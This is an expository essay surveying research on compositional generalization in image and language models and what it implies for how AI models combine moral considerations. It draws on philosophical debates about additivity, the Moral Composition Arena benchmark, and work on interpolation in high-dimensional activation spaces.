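Nobody could cover three quarters of the possible combinations of ten moral concepts, but large pretrained models seem to need less coverage. With only two combinations for each value of a concept, the best models recognised some concepts in unseen combinations more than 90 per cent of the time, though others much less reliably. In 2026 tests of three model families, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of per-concept vectors explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models whose representations fit these sums better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is only a correlation, but it held on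 all three datasets and across many model sizes.

### Borrowing an interaction from another case

A model might still reach +3 if the same interaction appeared elsewhere in its training data. *Learning by Analogy* gives the example of a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can picture it by remembering a chicken eating rice, because both birds have beaks and the beak is the part that touches the rice. The interaction is between lower-level parts that both scenes share.

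The paper turns this into a condition on the training data. It assumes that hidden variables, arranged in levels from abstract to detailed, generate each image. Each variable *z* depends on a few others, its parents Pa(z), through a fixed mechanism. A new combination *d* is within reach if, for every *z*, the training data contain some combination *d′* such that

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d′)

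Here supp stands for the set of values that can occur. The condition requires that every mechanism used in the new case received the same inputs in some training case. Different training cases can cover different mechanisms, and the interactions can take any form, including ones that no sum could express. The condition is easier to satisfy when each mechanism has few inputs.

For the doctor who edits the log, the lower-level parts might be an intrusion into someone's body or mind, the aim of healing, and a request from the person affected. Surgery combines all three, and there is plenty of text about it. If the same mechanism makes a requested, healing intrusion good in both cases, a model can learn it from surgery and apply it to the implant. The additive calculation gives 0 because it uses only the actor and the act, and neither label includes the patient's request.

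The analogy to surgery fails if the new case involves something that surgery does not. For example, an edit to a memory log might remove the patient's record of having asked for the edit, so they could no longer confirm or regret the request. A model that treated the edit as ordinary surgery might approve it too readily.

*Learning by Analogy* also proves that a learner can recover the hidden variables from data, again under strong assumptions. For example, the variables on one level must not influence one another directly, and the data must show each of them varying in its own way. The theory concerns pairs of texts and images. The researchers acknowledge that checking the hidden structure on real data is difficult, and their practical test does not check it. A method based on the theory raised the score of Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, from 63 to 79 points on a benchmark of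 complicated prompts, but the researchers also replaced the generator's text encoder and trained it on new data.

### How image generators learn to recombine

Two older studies of small image generators tracked this kind of learning during training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), the images varied in shape, colour and size, with two values for each. The researchers drew a *concept graph*, in which each of the eight combinations is a point and lines join combinations that differ in one property. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on large red circles and the three combinations one step away, leaving the other four unseen.

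The models learned the unseen combinations in order of their distance from the training data. They learned to draw those one step away after about 20 passes through the data. They learned the small blue triangle, which is two steps away, quite suddenly after about 40. They had long been able to produce the right shape and size, but they kept getting the colour wrong, and a picture counted as correct only if all three were right.

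Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs *n* component skills, and that at each step of training the model has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill it still lacks. After *t* steps, the probability that it has them all is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, the formula gives these results:

| Training steps | One skill | Ten skills together |
|---|---|---|
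| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

The component skills improve steadily, while the ability to combine them seems to appear suddenly. The formula assumes that skills are independent and never forgotten, which is unlikely to be true of a language model. Still, a verdict that depends on ten considerations can often go wrong even if the model handles each of them well. If the model had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

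The choice of training cases also mattered. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training data were small blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its training data separated being small from being a triangle. Adding examples of large blue triangles did not correct this, and adding small circles made the model forget other things it had learned. Similarly, if almost every story about editing a memory log had a villain who did it in secret, a language model might treat secrecy as part of editing.

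A model can have an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. In 2024 experiments by Park and colleagues, models asked for small blue circles drew something more familiar before getting them right. After about 6,000 training steps, the researchers could get correct small blue circles by adjusting the model's internal activations or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Ordinary prompts started to work only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did. A wrong verdict on an unfamiliar case is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot combine the concepts, because it may need a different prompt.

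They also found that incomplete descriptions slow learning. When they hid the word "red" in some descriptions of red triangles, the models took longer to learn to draw blue triangles. As they hid it more often, the triangles that were supposed to be blue came out purple and eventually red. Writing about moral situations often has similar omissions. A news report on an operation seldom mentions that the patient agreed to it, because readers assume it. A model trained on many such reports might associate approval with doctors instead of consent, and then approve of a doctor who edits a log without asking.

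*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about applying these results to language. The researchers changed one design choice at a time between two kinds of image generator. Generators trained to predict continuous quantities recombined concepts well, but one trained to choose from a fixed list of codes did much worse, especially on combinations two steps from the training data. Ordinary language models also choose from a fixed list, their vocabulary of tokens. In a preliminary test, the researchers taught Llama-3.2 two rules of a card puzzle separately and then gave it puzzles that needed both. It solved 4.87 per cent when it reasoned in words and 12.33 per cent when it reasoned with continuous vectors. Both results are poor, and the researchers say language needs a dedicated study.

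### Scale and coverage

Larger networks can do much better if their training covers the right combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, worked with families of artificial tasks, each of which combines up to *K* of *M* available modules. The number of tasks grows roughly as M^K. In their main family, a module is a table of numbers. A task adds up several of these tables, applies the result to an input and passes the outcome through a non-linear function:

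output = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

Here *x* is the input, the Θs are the chosen modules, the *z*s set how strongly each module counts, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final table that all tasks share. Because of ReLU, the output for two modules is generally not the sum of their separate outputs. The tasks therefore contain interactions between modules, all produced by the same rule.

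Standard networks learned this, and their accuracy on held-out tasks rose as the researchers increased the number of tasks and the size of the networks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks that received the task as a simple verbal instruction predicted the held-out outputs almost perfectly (R² = 1.00). The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can represent the whole family of tasks, to any chosen precision, with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to *M*, whereas a network that memorised every task would need exponentially many. The experiments suggest that ordinary training often finds such a compact solution.

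It was important that every module appeared in the training data and that no group of modules appeared only with one another. In the implant example, the data could easily fail the second condition. If doctors appeared only in text about bodies, and memory logs only in text about employers and parents, a model could know each concept well but have learned nothing that connects them.

The success also depends on how Redhardt and colleagues define a compositional family. The rule for combining modules has to be reasonably short, which excludes families in which every combination follows its own rule. Moral particularists think morality is a little like that, because a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, and no general rule determines when. If they are right about a region of moral concept space, a model could not work out the unseen combinations there from the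 ones it has seen, however much it was scaled up.

A model can still handle very strong interactions when all the cases share a short rule. In a *parity* task, the model must determine whether certain secret positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those positions reverses the answer, so no position has a fixed contribution. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), a model that wrote out its intermediate steps trained on 122 such tasks and then solved about 6,400 others, because every task repeats the same small step. A linear probe could also identify the secret positions from the model's activations as it worked. A model that reasons about a moral case one consideration at a time might benefit in the same way, provided some repeatable step connects the considerations.

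### Combining skills in language models

*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) cites a theoretical estimate that a language model with ten times as many parameters should be able to combine twice as many skills equally well. This progress is slow compared with the number of possible combinations. Going from combinations of two skills to combinations of eight would take a hundred times as many parameters.

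Their own experiments show that a model can combine a newly acquired skill with others. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained only a new vocabulary item for one skill, using examples that also involved other skills. The item then worked with skills that were not in those examples. They also found that a name alone can trigger a skill if the name is common enough. Adding the word "XOR", a logical operation, to a few worked examples improved models' answers more than adding a description of the operation did. The much rarer "XNOR" gave no such benefit. A familiar label such as "informed consent" may similarly draw on more of what a model has learned than a plain description of somebody agreeing to something.

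Post-training on separate skills is less promising. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small language models tasks with data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations. They rewarded all the models only for a correct final answer.

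Training models on single operations often made them better at those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest in tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. In those tasks, every model was almost perfect at the single operations, but the scores of models trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the tasks got longer.

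He and colleagues explain the gap with a limit on the probability of failure:

Pr(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error on isolated operations, and *C* measures how poorly isolated practice covers the situations that arise partway through a longer task. Even with ideal coverage, *C* is at least the number of steps. With a 1 per cent error rate on isolated steps, the best the formula can guarantee over twenty steps is a failure rate of no more than 20 per cent. If a combined task creates situations that never arise in isolation, the formula gives no guarantee. A set of moral examples that each teach one lesson (respect consent, keep medical records private, prevent harm) could therefore leave a model unprepared for a case in which all three apply.

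Even practice on whole tasks helped only a little when a task needed a new skill. Models that had learned to build search trees for single numbers improved little at building them for two-dimensional points, which requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Direct training on the harder task helped much more. Gains were also modest on known tasks rewritten as stories about clinic appointments or travel between planets. The practised skill carried over better to search trees of different shapes, which use the same operations.

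The models in this study had only four to eight billion parameters, and every task had one correct answer, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for a large model giving moral advice. The distinction between a new arrangement and a new skill still matters for the doctor who edits the log. The case is a new arrangement of familiar parts if the patient's request works as it does in surgery. But if consent to a change in one's own memory needs a different kind of reasoning, the model lacks a skill, and practice with neighbouring cells may not help much.

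### What moral verdicts would require

These results would carry over to moral judgment only if a language model represents the relevant concepts separately. Some evidence suggests that models have separate directions for broad moral concerns. However, the vision theorem requires these directions to be orthogonal, and the direction for goodness also partly tracks grammar and price. Researchers could apply the same measurements to the 27-cell grid by checking how well a sum of vectors for actor, act and record reproduces a model's activations for each cell.

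The training data would also have to connect those concepts. If the data are public, researchers can search for text that links doctors with memory, or editing with consent, but showing that the text includes the facts that determine the verdict is much harder. The image experiments had accurate labels for almost everything that mattered, whereas people writing about moral questions leave much unsaid and often disagree about the verdict.

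Finally, the interactions would have to recur across different kinds of cases. Researchers have found that the parts of a situation don't always contribute additively to moral verdicts, so a model cannot simply add them up. Some interactions clearly recur. For example, consent makes a large difference to surgery, tattoos and boxing, and a model could learn its effect from any of these. Other interactions may be specific to one kind of case. Nobody knows what share of moral interactions recur, and that share determines how much a model could learn from familiar cases, even with ideal representations and data.

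None of these experiments tested moral verdicts. The most important open question is whether a language model that has learned an interaction in one moral setting will apply it to a cell in another setting where adding up the parts gives a different answer. The example of the doctor and the memory log could test this. Researchers would confirm that the model rates the three known cells at about −1, −3 and +2, check that the fourth is missing from the training data, and then ask the model to rate it. A rating near 0 would suggest addition, one near −3 that the model treats the doctor's edit like the parent's, and one near +3 that it has carried over the effect of the patient's request.

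A rating of +3 could also come from a general tendency to approve of doctors, so the researchers would have to ask again about a patient who had refused the edit and see whether the rating falls. To find out whether the model learned the interaction from text about surgery, they would have to train a second model without that text. This is currently practical only for small models.

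## How models weigh several moral considerations together

If every moral consideration had a fixed weight, a model could judge a new combination by adding up weights it had learned from familiar cases. Consent might always add five points to an act's score, and deceit might always subtract four. Some ethical theories work this way. In classical utilitarianism, pleasure always counts in favour of an act, pain always counts against it, and the act with the best total is right. Philosophers disagree about whether other moral considerations also have fixed weights. Language models' verdicts approximately fit this additive pattern, at least when the models compare people on the basis of two separate deeds.

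### Kagan's argument against adding up

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that this method quietly depends on addition. An argument by James Rachels shows what he had in mind. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels reasons as follows:

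1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a feature is morally relevant, any two cases that differ only in that feature differ in moral status.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die is not morally relevant in itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan rejects the third step because he thinks it presupposes an *additive assumption*, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. If killing always affected an act's score by the same amount, any effect would make Smith's act score lower than Jones's, so equal scores would show that killing has no effect. But if features combine in some other way, killing could make no difference in this case and still matter a great deal in others.

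One reason to doubt the assumption is that other pairs of cases support the opposite conclusion. Suppose one person pushes a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, while another, for the same reason, leaves a stranger lying on the track. Many people would find the push far worse. By the third step, this pair would prove that killing is worse in itself than letting die, while Rachels's pair would prove that it is not. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the step must be unsound.

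Kagan also asks why features should combine by addition instead of multiplication or some other function. Suppose a lack of consent doubles the wrongness of reading an implant's log. If the log holds only battery readings, the intrusion scores 0, and doubling that score changes nothing. If the log holds memories and the intrusion scores −4, the missing consent lowers the score to −8. A researcher who varied consent only in the battery case would wrongly conclude that consent never matters.

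In the ten stories that Fränken and colleagues tested, it made no clear difference to the models' judgments whether the agent acted or merely let the harm happen. If Kagan is right, the distinction could still affect the same models' judgments in other stories.

Additivity may not be a substantive claim for some ways of dividing up a case. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that it is substantive only when the parts can exist without the rest, as a tabletop can exist without a table. By contrast, nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Similarly, nobody can edit a log without being a parent, a doctor or somebody else, so the separate value of "edit" may be partly a matter of convention. Two deeds by the same person are easier to separate, because either could have happened without the other.

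### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, goes further than Kagan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that the same feature can make one act better, make another worse and make no difference to a third, a view he calls *holism* about reasons. Breaking the law usually counts against an act, but can count in its favour if the point is to protest against an intrusive law. Being considerate normally makes an act better, but it doesn't make wiping a torturer's brow any better.

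Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, separates this claim from a second particularist claim, that no finite formula turns the reasons in a case into an overall verdict. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, illegality could count against an act in one case and for it in another, and still add up with the other reasons each time. Berker argues that anyone who accepts both claims no longer has a clear idea of what a reason is. He compares reasons to gravity. In Newton's physics, one body pulls on another with the same force whatever else is nearby, and the separate pulls add up. If neither were true, it would be hard to say what one body's pull amounted to. A researcher who reports how much weight a model gives to privacy also relies on some constancy of this kind.

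*Generalists*, who think that moral judgment depends on principles, reply that Dancy describes the features too loosely. A promise may not always be a reason to act, but perhaps a promise to do something moral, made without duress, always is. Generalists add a condition for each new counterexample until the feature's weight is fixed.

The same reply can deal with some cases that no set of weights seems to fit. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, represents each consideration by a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the consideration is present and −1 if it is absent, and gives it a weight wᵢ. In one version of the additive model, we ought to do something if

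w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ 0

Suppose that a bomb explodes only if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. They currently match, and two villains each plan to flip one. We ought to panic only if exactly one villain succeeds. The sum must be negative if both succeed, so w₁ + w₂ < 0, and also if both fail, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. But a defender of fixed weights can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that this single feature always has the same weight.

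Keeling thinks the additive model fails anyway, because some acts require both of two considerations, while for others either one is enough. In this model, either pattern forces the two weights to be equal, so the sum is exactly zero when only one consideration is present. Treating zero as "yes" gives the wrong answer for acts that require both, and treating it as "no" gives the wrong answer for acts that require only one.

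Dancy replies that generalists confuse a reason with the conditions that allow it to count as one. The promise is a reason to act, while the absence of duress is only an *enabling condition*. Brad Hooker considers this distinction unnecessary and argues that, even if it is sound, it does not entail particularism.

How often these longer descriptions recur matters more for a model that has to judge new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) mentions the worry that a reason made up of many facts may rarely occur twice. A model could learn the weight of a promise from thousands of texts, but perhaps not the weight of a promise with eight conditions attached.

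Generalists have a better answer if the conditions follow a pattern. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act whenever it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. The moral weight of happiness then depends on context but still follows a rule. If a limited number of conditions determine in regular ways whether a reason counts, a model could learn them from familiar cases and apply them to unfamiliar ones.

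### Exceptions to moral rules

An early test of language models used cases in which a familiar rule might not apply. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 short cases about three rules. Sixty-six are about cutting in line, 54 are about interfering with a neighbour's property, and 28 are about a rule the researchers invented, which bans cannonball jumps into the pool at a summer camp.

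The researchers varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit and who would be harmed. People's answers changed sharply with these features. Fewer than 5 per cent of people would let somebody whose flight left in three hours skip the line, but 88 per cent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar order first. Only 3 per cent thought it was acceptable for a man to break all his neighbour's windows for 100 dollars, but 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger threatened to kill his son unless he did.

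The invented rule illustrates both sides of the dispute about particularism. In some versions, the camp bans cannonballs to protect artwork from splashes, and in others to avoid distracting children with the noise. If a small child jumps quietly but makes a big splash, the splash counts against the jump in the first version but not in the second, as Dancy would expect. A generalist can reply that the relevant feature is defeating the rule's purpose, which counts against a jump in either version.

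Jin and colleagues then asked language models to predict whether most people would allow each exception. They got the best results by asking InstructGPT a series of questions based on a theory of human moral reasoning. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 6.2 per cent higher than that of the best existing model.

The researchers designed the cases to be unlikely to appear in any training data, but they only presumed that the cases were absent, and the cases have been public since 2022. The models tested are now several generations old. A yes-or-no prediction also does not show how much each consideration contributed. To measure that, a researcher needs the same model's judgments of each consideration separately and of the whole case.

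### The Moral Composition Arena

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the Moral Composition Arena, a benchmark in which a model repeatedly judges which of two people is morally better. The model is given one past act for each person in the first part and two in the second.

The benchmark has 229 acts, of which 149 come from published psychology studies. The researchers added the other 80 to include more extreme virtues and wrongs. Each act mainly concerns care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A language model graded the acts from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue. The median grade from three human raters matched the model's grade for 207 acts.

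For the second part, the researchers picked one act for each of the five concerns at each of four levels, leaving out neutral acts. These 20 acts form 190 pairs. Removing the 30 pairs in which both acts involve the same concern leaves 160 two-act profiles. One profile describes a person who pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning vehicle and also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing.

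In May 2026, ten frontier models from nine companies made 17,134 choices between single acts and 12,000 between profiles, or 29,134 in total. The researchers turned these choices into *Elo ratings*, a system that originated in chess. Every act or profile starts at 1000. Before each comparison between A and B, the formula gives A an expected score based on the current ratings R:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

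After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If two acts both start at 1000, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. If an act rated 1100 beats one rated 1000, it gains only about 12 points, because its predicted chance of winning was already 64 per cent.

The main analysis is a regression, which fits a straight line for each model:

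profile rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

Here α is a constant, and the slope β is how many points the profile's rating rises for each extra point in the sum. If a model simply added up the acts, β should be about 1 and the profiles should lie close to the line.

On average, the summed ratings explained 73 per cent of the variance in the profile ratings, ranging from 56 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 per cent for Qwen3.5-Flash. This close fit is weak evidence for addition in particular, because almost any rule in which both acts count would produce a strong correlation. The mean slope was 0.862, so a profile whose sum was 100 points higher than another's was rated only about 86 points higher on average.

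The rating procedure itself could produce a slope below 1, so Zhang and colleagues tested it on an artificial judge that they knew to be additive. For each model, they treated its ratings of single acts as the true values, gave each profile the exact sum of its acts' values, and had the judge always choose the option with the higher value. They then recalculated all the ratings from these choices, ten times per model. The mean slope was 0.973, so the procedure accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Correcting for it raises the models' mean slope to 0.889, and every model stays below 1. However, real models sometimes choose inconsistently, which the artificial judge never does. The researchers therefore use the corrected slope to describe how the two sets of ratings relate, not to measure how a model combines acts internally.

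### The extra weight of an extreme virtue

The clearest departure from the additive prediction appears when the sums are almost equal. The researchers compared profiles that combine an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as the rescuer who drank at work, with profiles that combine two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The summed ratings averaged 2119 for the first group and 2120 for the second. Yet the first group's profile ratings averaged 35 points more, and the gap was positive in all ten models. It also survived several checks:

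| Analysis | Gap in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 35.0 | 24.5 to 43.0 |
| Human grades instead of the model's | 36.9 | 27.3 to 43.8 |
| Only profiles with sums within 20 points of each other | 40.1 | 18.6 to 52.8 |
| A curve instead of a straight line | 35.4 | 11.4 to 54.2 |
| Without acts that won or lost every comparison | 42.6 | 30.8 to 51.6 |

Taken at face value, a 35-point lead means a 55 per cent chance of winning a comparison, so the effect is consistent but fairly small. The intervals cover only the randomness in the models' choices, not how much the gap would change with a different set of 20 acts. The choice of acts may well matter, because the five "minor virtues" include both reading posts that honour veterans and volunteering to treat contagious patients in a deadly epidemic.

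The gap could also arise if models add up the acts' values on a different scale from the ratings. A rating mostly reflects which acts an act beats, not by how much. If a model values a rescue from a burning car more than the rating suggests, it would still prefer the rescuer who drank at work even if it only added up values. Comparing models with the artificial judge cannot reveal this, because that judge treats the ratings as the true values. Dropping the acts that won every comparison helps, but an act that won nearly every comparison is almost as hard to place on the scale. A more direct test would fit one value for each of the 20 acts to the 160 profile ratings, then check whether the remaining errors depend on which acts appear together.

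The models largely share this departure, whatever its source. The amounts by which profiles scored above or below each model's own line had a mean correlation of 0.565 between models. If one of these models gives unexpected weight to a combination of deeds, the others are likely to do so too, so asking several models would not be much of an independent check.

### How people judge mixed deeds

Psychologists studied the same question in people long before language models existed, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the main findings. In 1972, Michael Birnbaum found that when people judged someone who had committed two wrongs, their judgment was closer to that of the worse wrong alone than a simple average would be. In 1974, Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum found that good deeds only partly made up for a bad one. Susan Fiske reported in 1980 that negative or extreme behaviour has extra influence on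 impressions of a person. Samuel Johnson and Jaye Ahn (2021) found that a large good deed offsets a wrong only slightly better than a small one, while Justin Landy and Alexander Perry (2024) found that averaging describes judgments of character well.

The models resemble people in some of these respects. They rated two minor wrongs above an extreme wrong combined with a minor virtue, which fits the finding that good deeds only partly make up for bad ones. However, the summed ratings in this comparison were less evenly matched. The extra weight the models gave to an extreme virtue fits Fiske's result but is harder to reconcile with Johnson and Ahn's.

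The Arena study also gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. In five of them, one profile had a much higher summed rating, and participants picked the profile that the models rated higher 91 per cent of the time. The other five compared a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to one with two minor virtues. Participants agreed with the models on only 62 per cent of these choices, with an interval of 49 to 76 per cent, so the result is compatible with an even split. All ten models rated the same profile higher in each of these comparisons.

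This contrast somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people. The human figures count individual choices, whereas each model's ranking summarises many choices and does not show how close they were. Most participants (56 to 72 per cent) also favoured the models' preferred profile in each of the five divisive comparisons. Still, a user who asked several of these models about such a case could easily think that people agree on it.

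### Two deeds and a single unfamiliar act

Judging a person on two separate deeds is simpler than judging the doctor who edits a memory log. The rescue and the drinks at work don't change each other's meaning, but a patient's request can turn an intrusion into a treatment. The Arena therefore tests how models add up separate deeds, and gives little evidence about how they handle features that alter each other within one act. It also has models judge who is the better person, and a model might use a different rule to decide what somebody should do.

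The design cannot distinguish adding from averaging either. Suppose one person has saved a life and another has saved a life and returned a lost wallet. Adding puts the second person ahead, while averaging puts them behind because the wallet lowers their average. In the Arena, every profile has exactly two acts, so the average is always half the sum and both rules rank the profiles the same way. All the choices also came from one wording of the question, which did not allow ties.

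The researchers also did not show that the profiles were absent from the models' training data. Many of the acts come from published studies, but the pairs are presumably rare because nobody had a reason to write about them together. The results are therefore evidence about unusual combinations of familiar acts, and these combinations are only presumed to be new to the models.

Models may also lack a stable ranking of moral values to measure. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They tested whether the choices were *transitive*, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices (twelve per model), the model's choices at least weakly followed a single order, but in only 8 did they follow that order with at least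 90 per cent probability on every pair. When the researchers showed the same pairs in reverse order, the rankings or the violations of transitivity changed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging hid most of this instability. After Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's twelve sets, four of the five models ranked the violations coherently, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the mildest. These pooled rankings did not match the models' behaviour in any individual set.

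Elo ratings could hide the same problem, because the formula rates every item even if the choices are circular. There are reasons to think the Arena's ratings are not just an artefact of this kind. The profile ratings of different models had a mean correlation of 0.94, and the models chose the first option only 51 per cent of the time overall. Wasson and colleagues also read the models' choices before any reasoning, whereas the Arena used each model's default settings. But the Arena showed each pair of profiles to a model only once, in one order. Presenting every pair in both orders, and checking for circular choices before calculating ratings, would show how far a model's choices depend on the deeds themselves.

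## Judging cases that lie between familiar ones

A parent who receives an automatic weekly summary of a child's messages is doing something between glancing at the notifications and reading every message. Even if a model has learned from plenty of text about both familiar cases, it still has to judge whether the summary is acceptable.

Researchers can study such gaps by rewriting a scenario in small steps. For example, the parent might see only that a message has arrived, then who sent it, then its first line, then a summary, and finally the whole text. Each step is an ordinary sentence that people can judge too. Researchers can also average the model's activations for the two familiar cases. This lets them control exactly where an intermediate point lies between the two cases, but the point may not represent any situation. The two methods can also give different results, because the model's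 activation for the parent with the summary may be far from the average.

### Halfway along a straight line

Let x₀ and x₁ be a model's activations for two familiar cases. The points on the straight line between them are

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear probe reads the verdict from an activation x with the score s = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum. Putting x(t) into this formula gives

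s(t) = (1 − t)(w·x₀ + b) + t(w·x₁ + b) = (1 − t)s₀ + t·s₁

The score at any point on the line is therefore a weighted average of the two end scores, so it never falls outside their range. If glancing at notifications scores −1 and reading every message scores −7, a point a quarter of the way along scores −2.5. That seems reasonable for monitoring, which generally gets worse as it becomes more intrusive.

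The probe's formula does not work for every case. A surgeon may be right either to decline a risky operation or to carry it out, but opening the patient and then walking away is terrible. Suppose the true scores are +2 for declining, +4 for completing the operation and −8 for stopping halfway. The formula scores the midpoint as the average of the other two, which is +3. Fitting the probe to more examples would not help, because the formula takes this average whatever the weights and constant are. The opposite pattern also occurs, as when it is wrong to give a patient in agony no painkiller or a fatal dose, but right to give a moderate one.

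A language model can do better than this because it is more than one weighted sum. Its layers also apply nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a single one is enough for the surgeon. Let c be the share of the operation that the surgeon has completed, and let the score be

s = 2 − 20c + 44·ReLU(c − 0.5)

The last term is zero up to the halfway point, so the score falls from 2 to −8. After that, the last term grows quickly and the score rises to 4 at completion.

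However, examples of only declined and completed operations give a model no basis for choosing this formula over s = 2 + 2c, which fits both cases equally well. The model would have to learn from other examples, such as a roofer who strips a roof and leaves before the rain, that stopping partway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. It would then have to apply that pattern to surgery, as in the borrowing of interactions between cases discussed earlier.

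Nonlinear layers before the verdict can also help. The sentence "the surgeon opened the patient and went home" has its own activation, which earlier layers may have moved far from the line between the activations for declining and completing the operation. A linear probe could then give it −8, so a model may judge the written case correctly even though the average of the two familiar activations scores +3.

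### Whether new cases lie between old ones

The usual way to extend the idea of "between" from two known cases to billions is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun define interpolation as a new point falling inside the hull and extrapolation as one falling outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens.

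*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made a similar point and explained it geometrically. In many dimensions, nearly all of an object's volume lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains more than 99 per cent of the volume. A new point is therefore very likely to lie beyond the old ones in at least one direction.

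Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if *N* is smaller. Because the theorem describes a limit, it is only a rough guide for any particular *d*. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. Olmo 3's 3.87 billion training documents would be enough for about 76 dimensions, but even a small language model may use 2,048 numbers for one activation.

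Texts are not scattered evenly through a ball, so the evidence from real data matters more. The researchers took a network trained to recognise photographs and picked some of the 512 numbers it uses to represent an image. They then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
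| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues show that interpolation in their sense can still be unlikely even if real data use far fewer dimensions than the list of numbers has. A winding road, for example, is one-dimensional even though it crosses a three-dimensional landscape. If a path keeps turning into new dimensions, a point on it is generally not an average of other points on it. The hull depends on the smallest *flat* space that contains all the data, and for a winding path that space can have many dimensions. They conclude that falling outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a network will succeed, since good networks regularly handle points outside it.

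In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts these facts but measures "between" in a compressed version of the network's activations instead of the full space. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units, then trained an autoencoder on that layer. An autoencoder compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and tries to rebuild the original from it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to rebuild the activations without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

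Compression alone can create this appearance. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many corners then seemed to lie in the middle of the rest. The classifiers' unchanged accuracy partly answers this worry, because it shows that the eight numbers still contained the information the networks needed to classify the images.

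Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than whether a test image was inside the hull. The comparison used a compressed space of 16 numbers, where about half of the test images were inside the hull. An image inside the hull but far from any training example was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside but close to an example was usually classified correctly.

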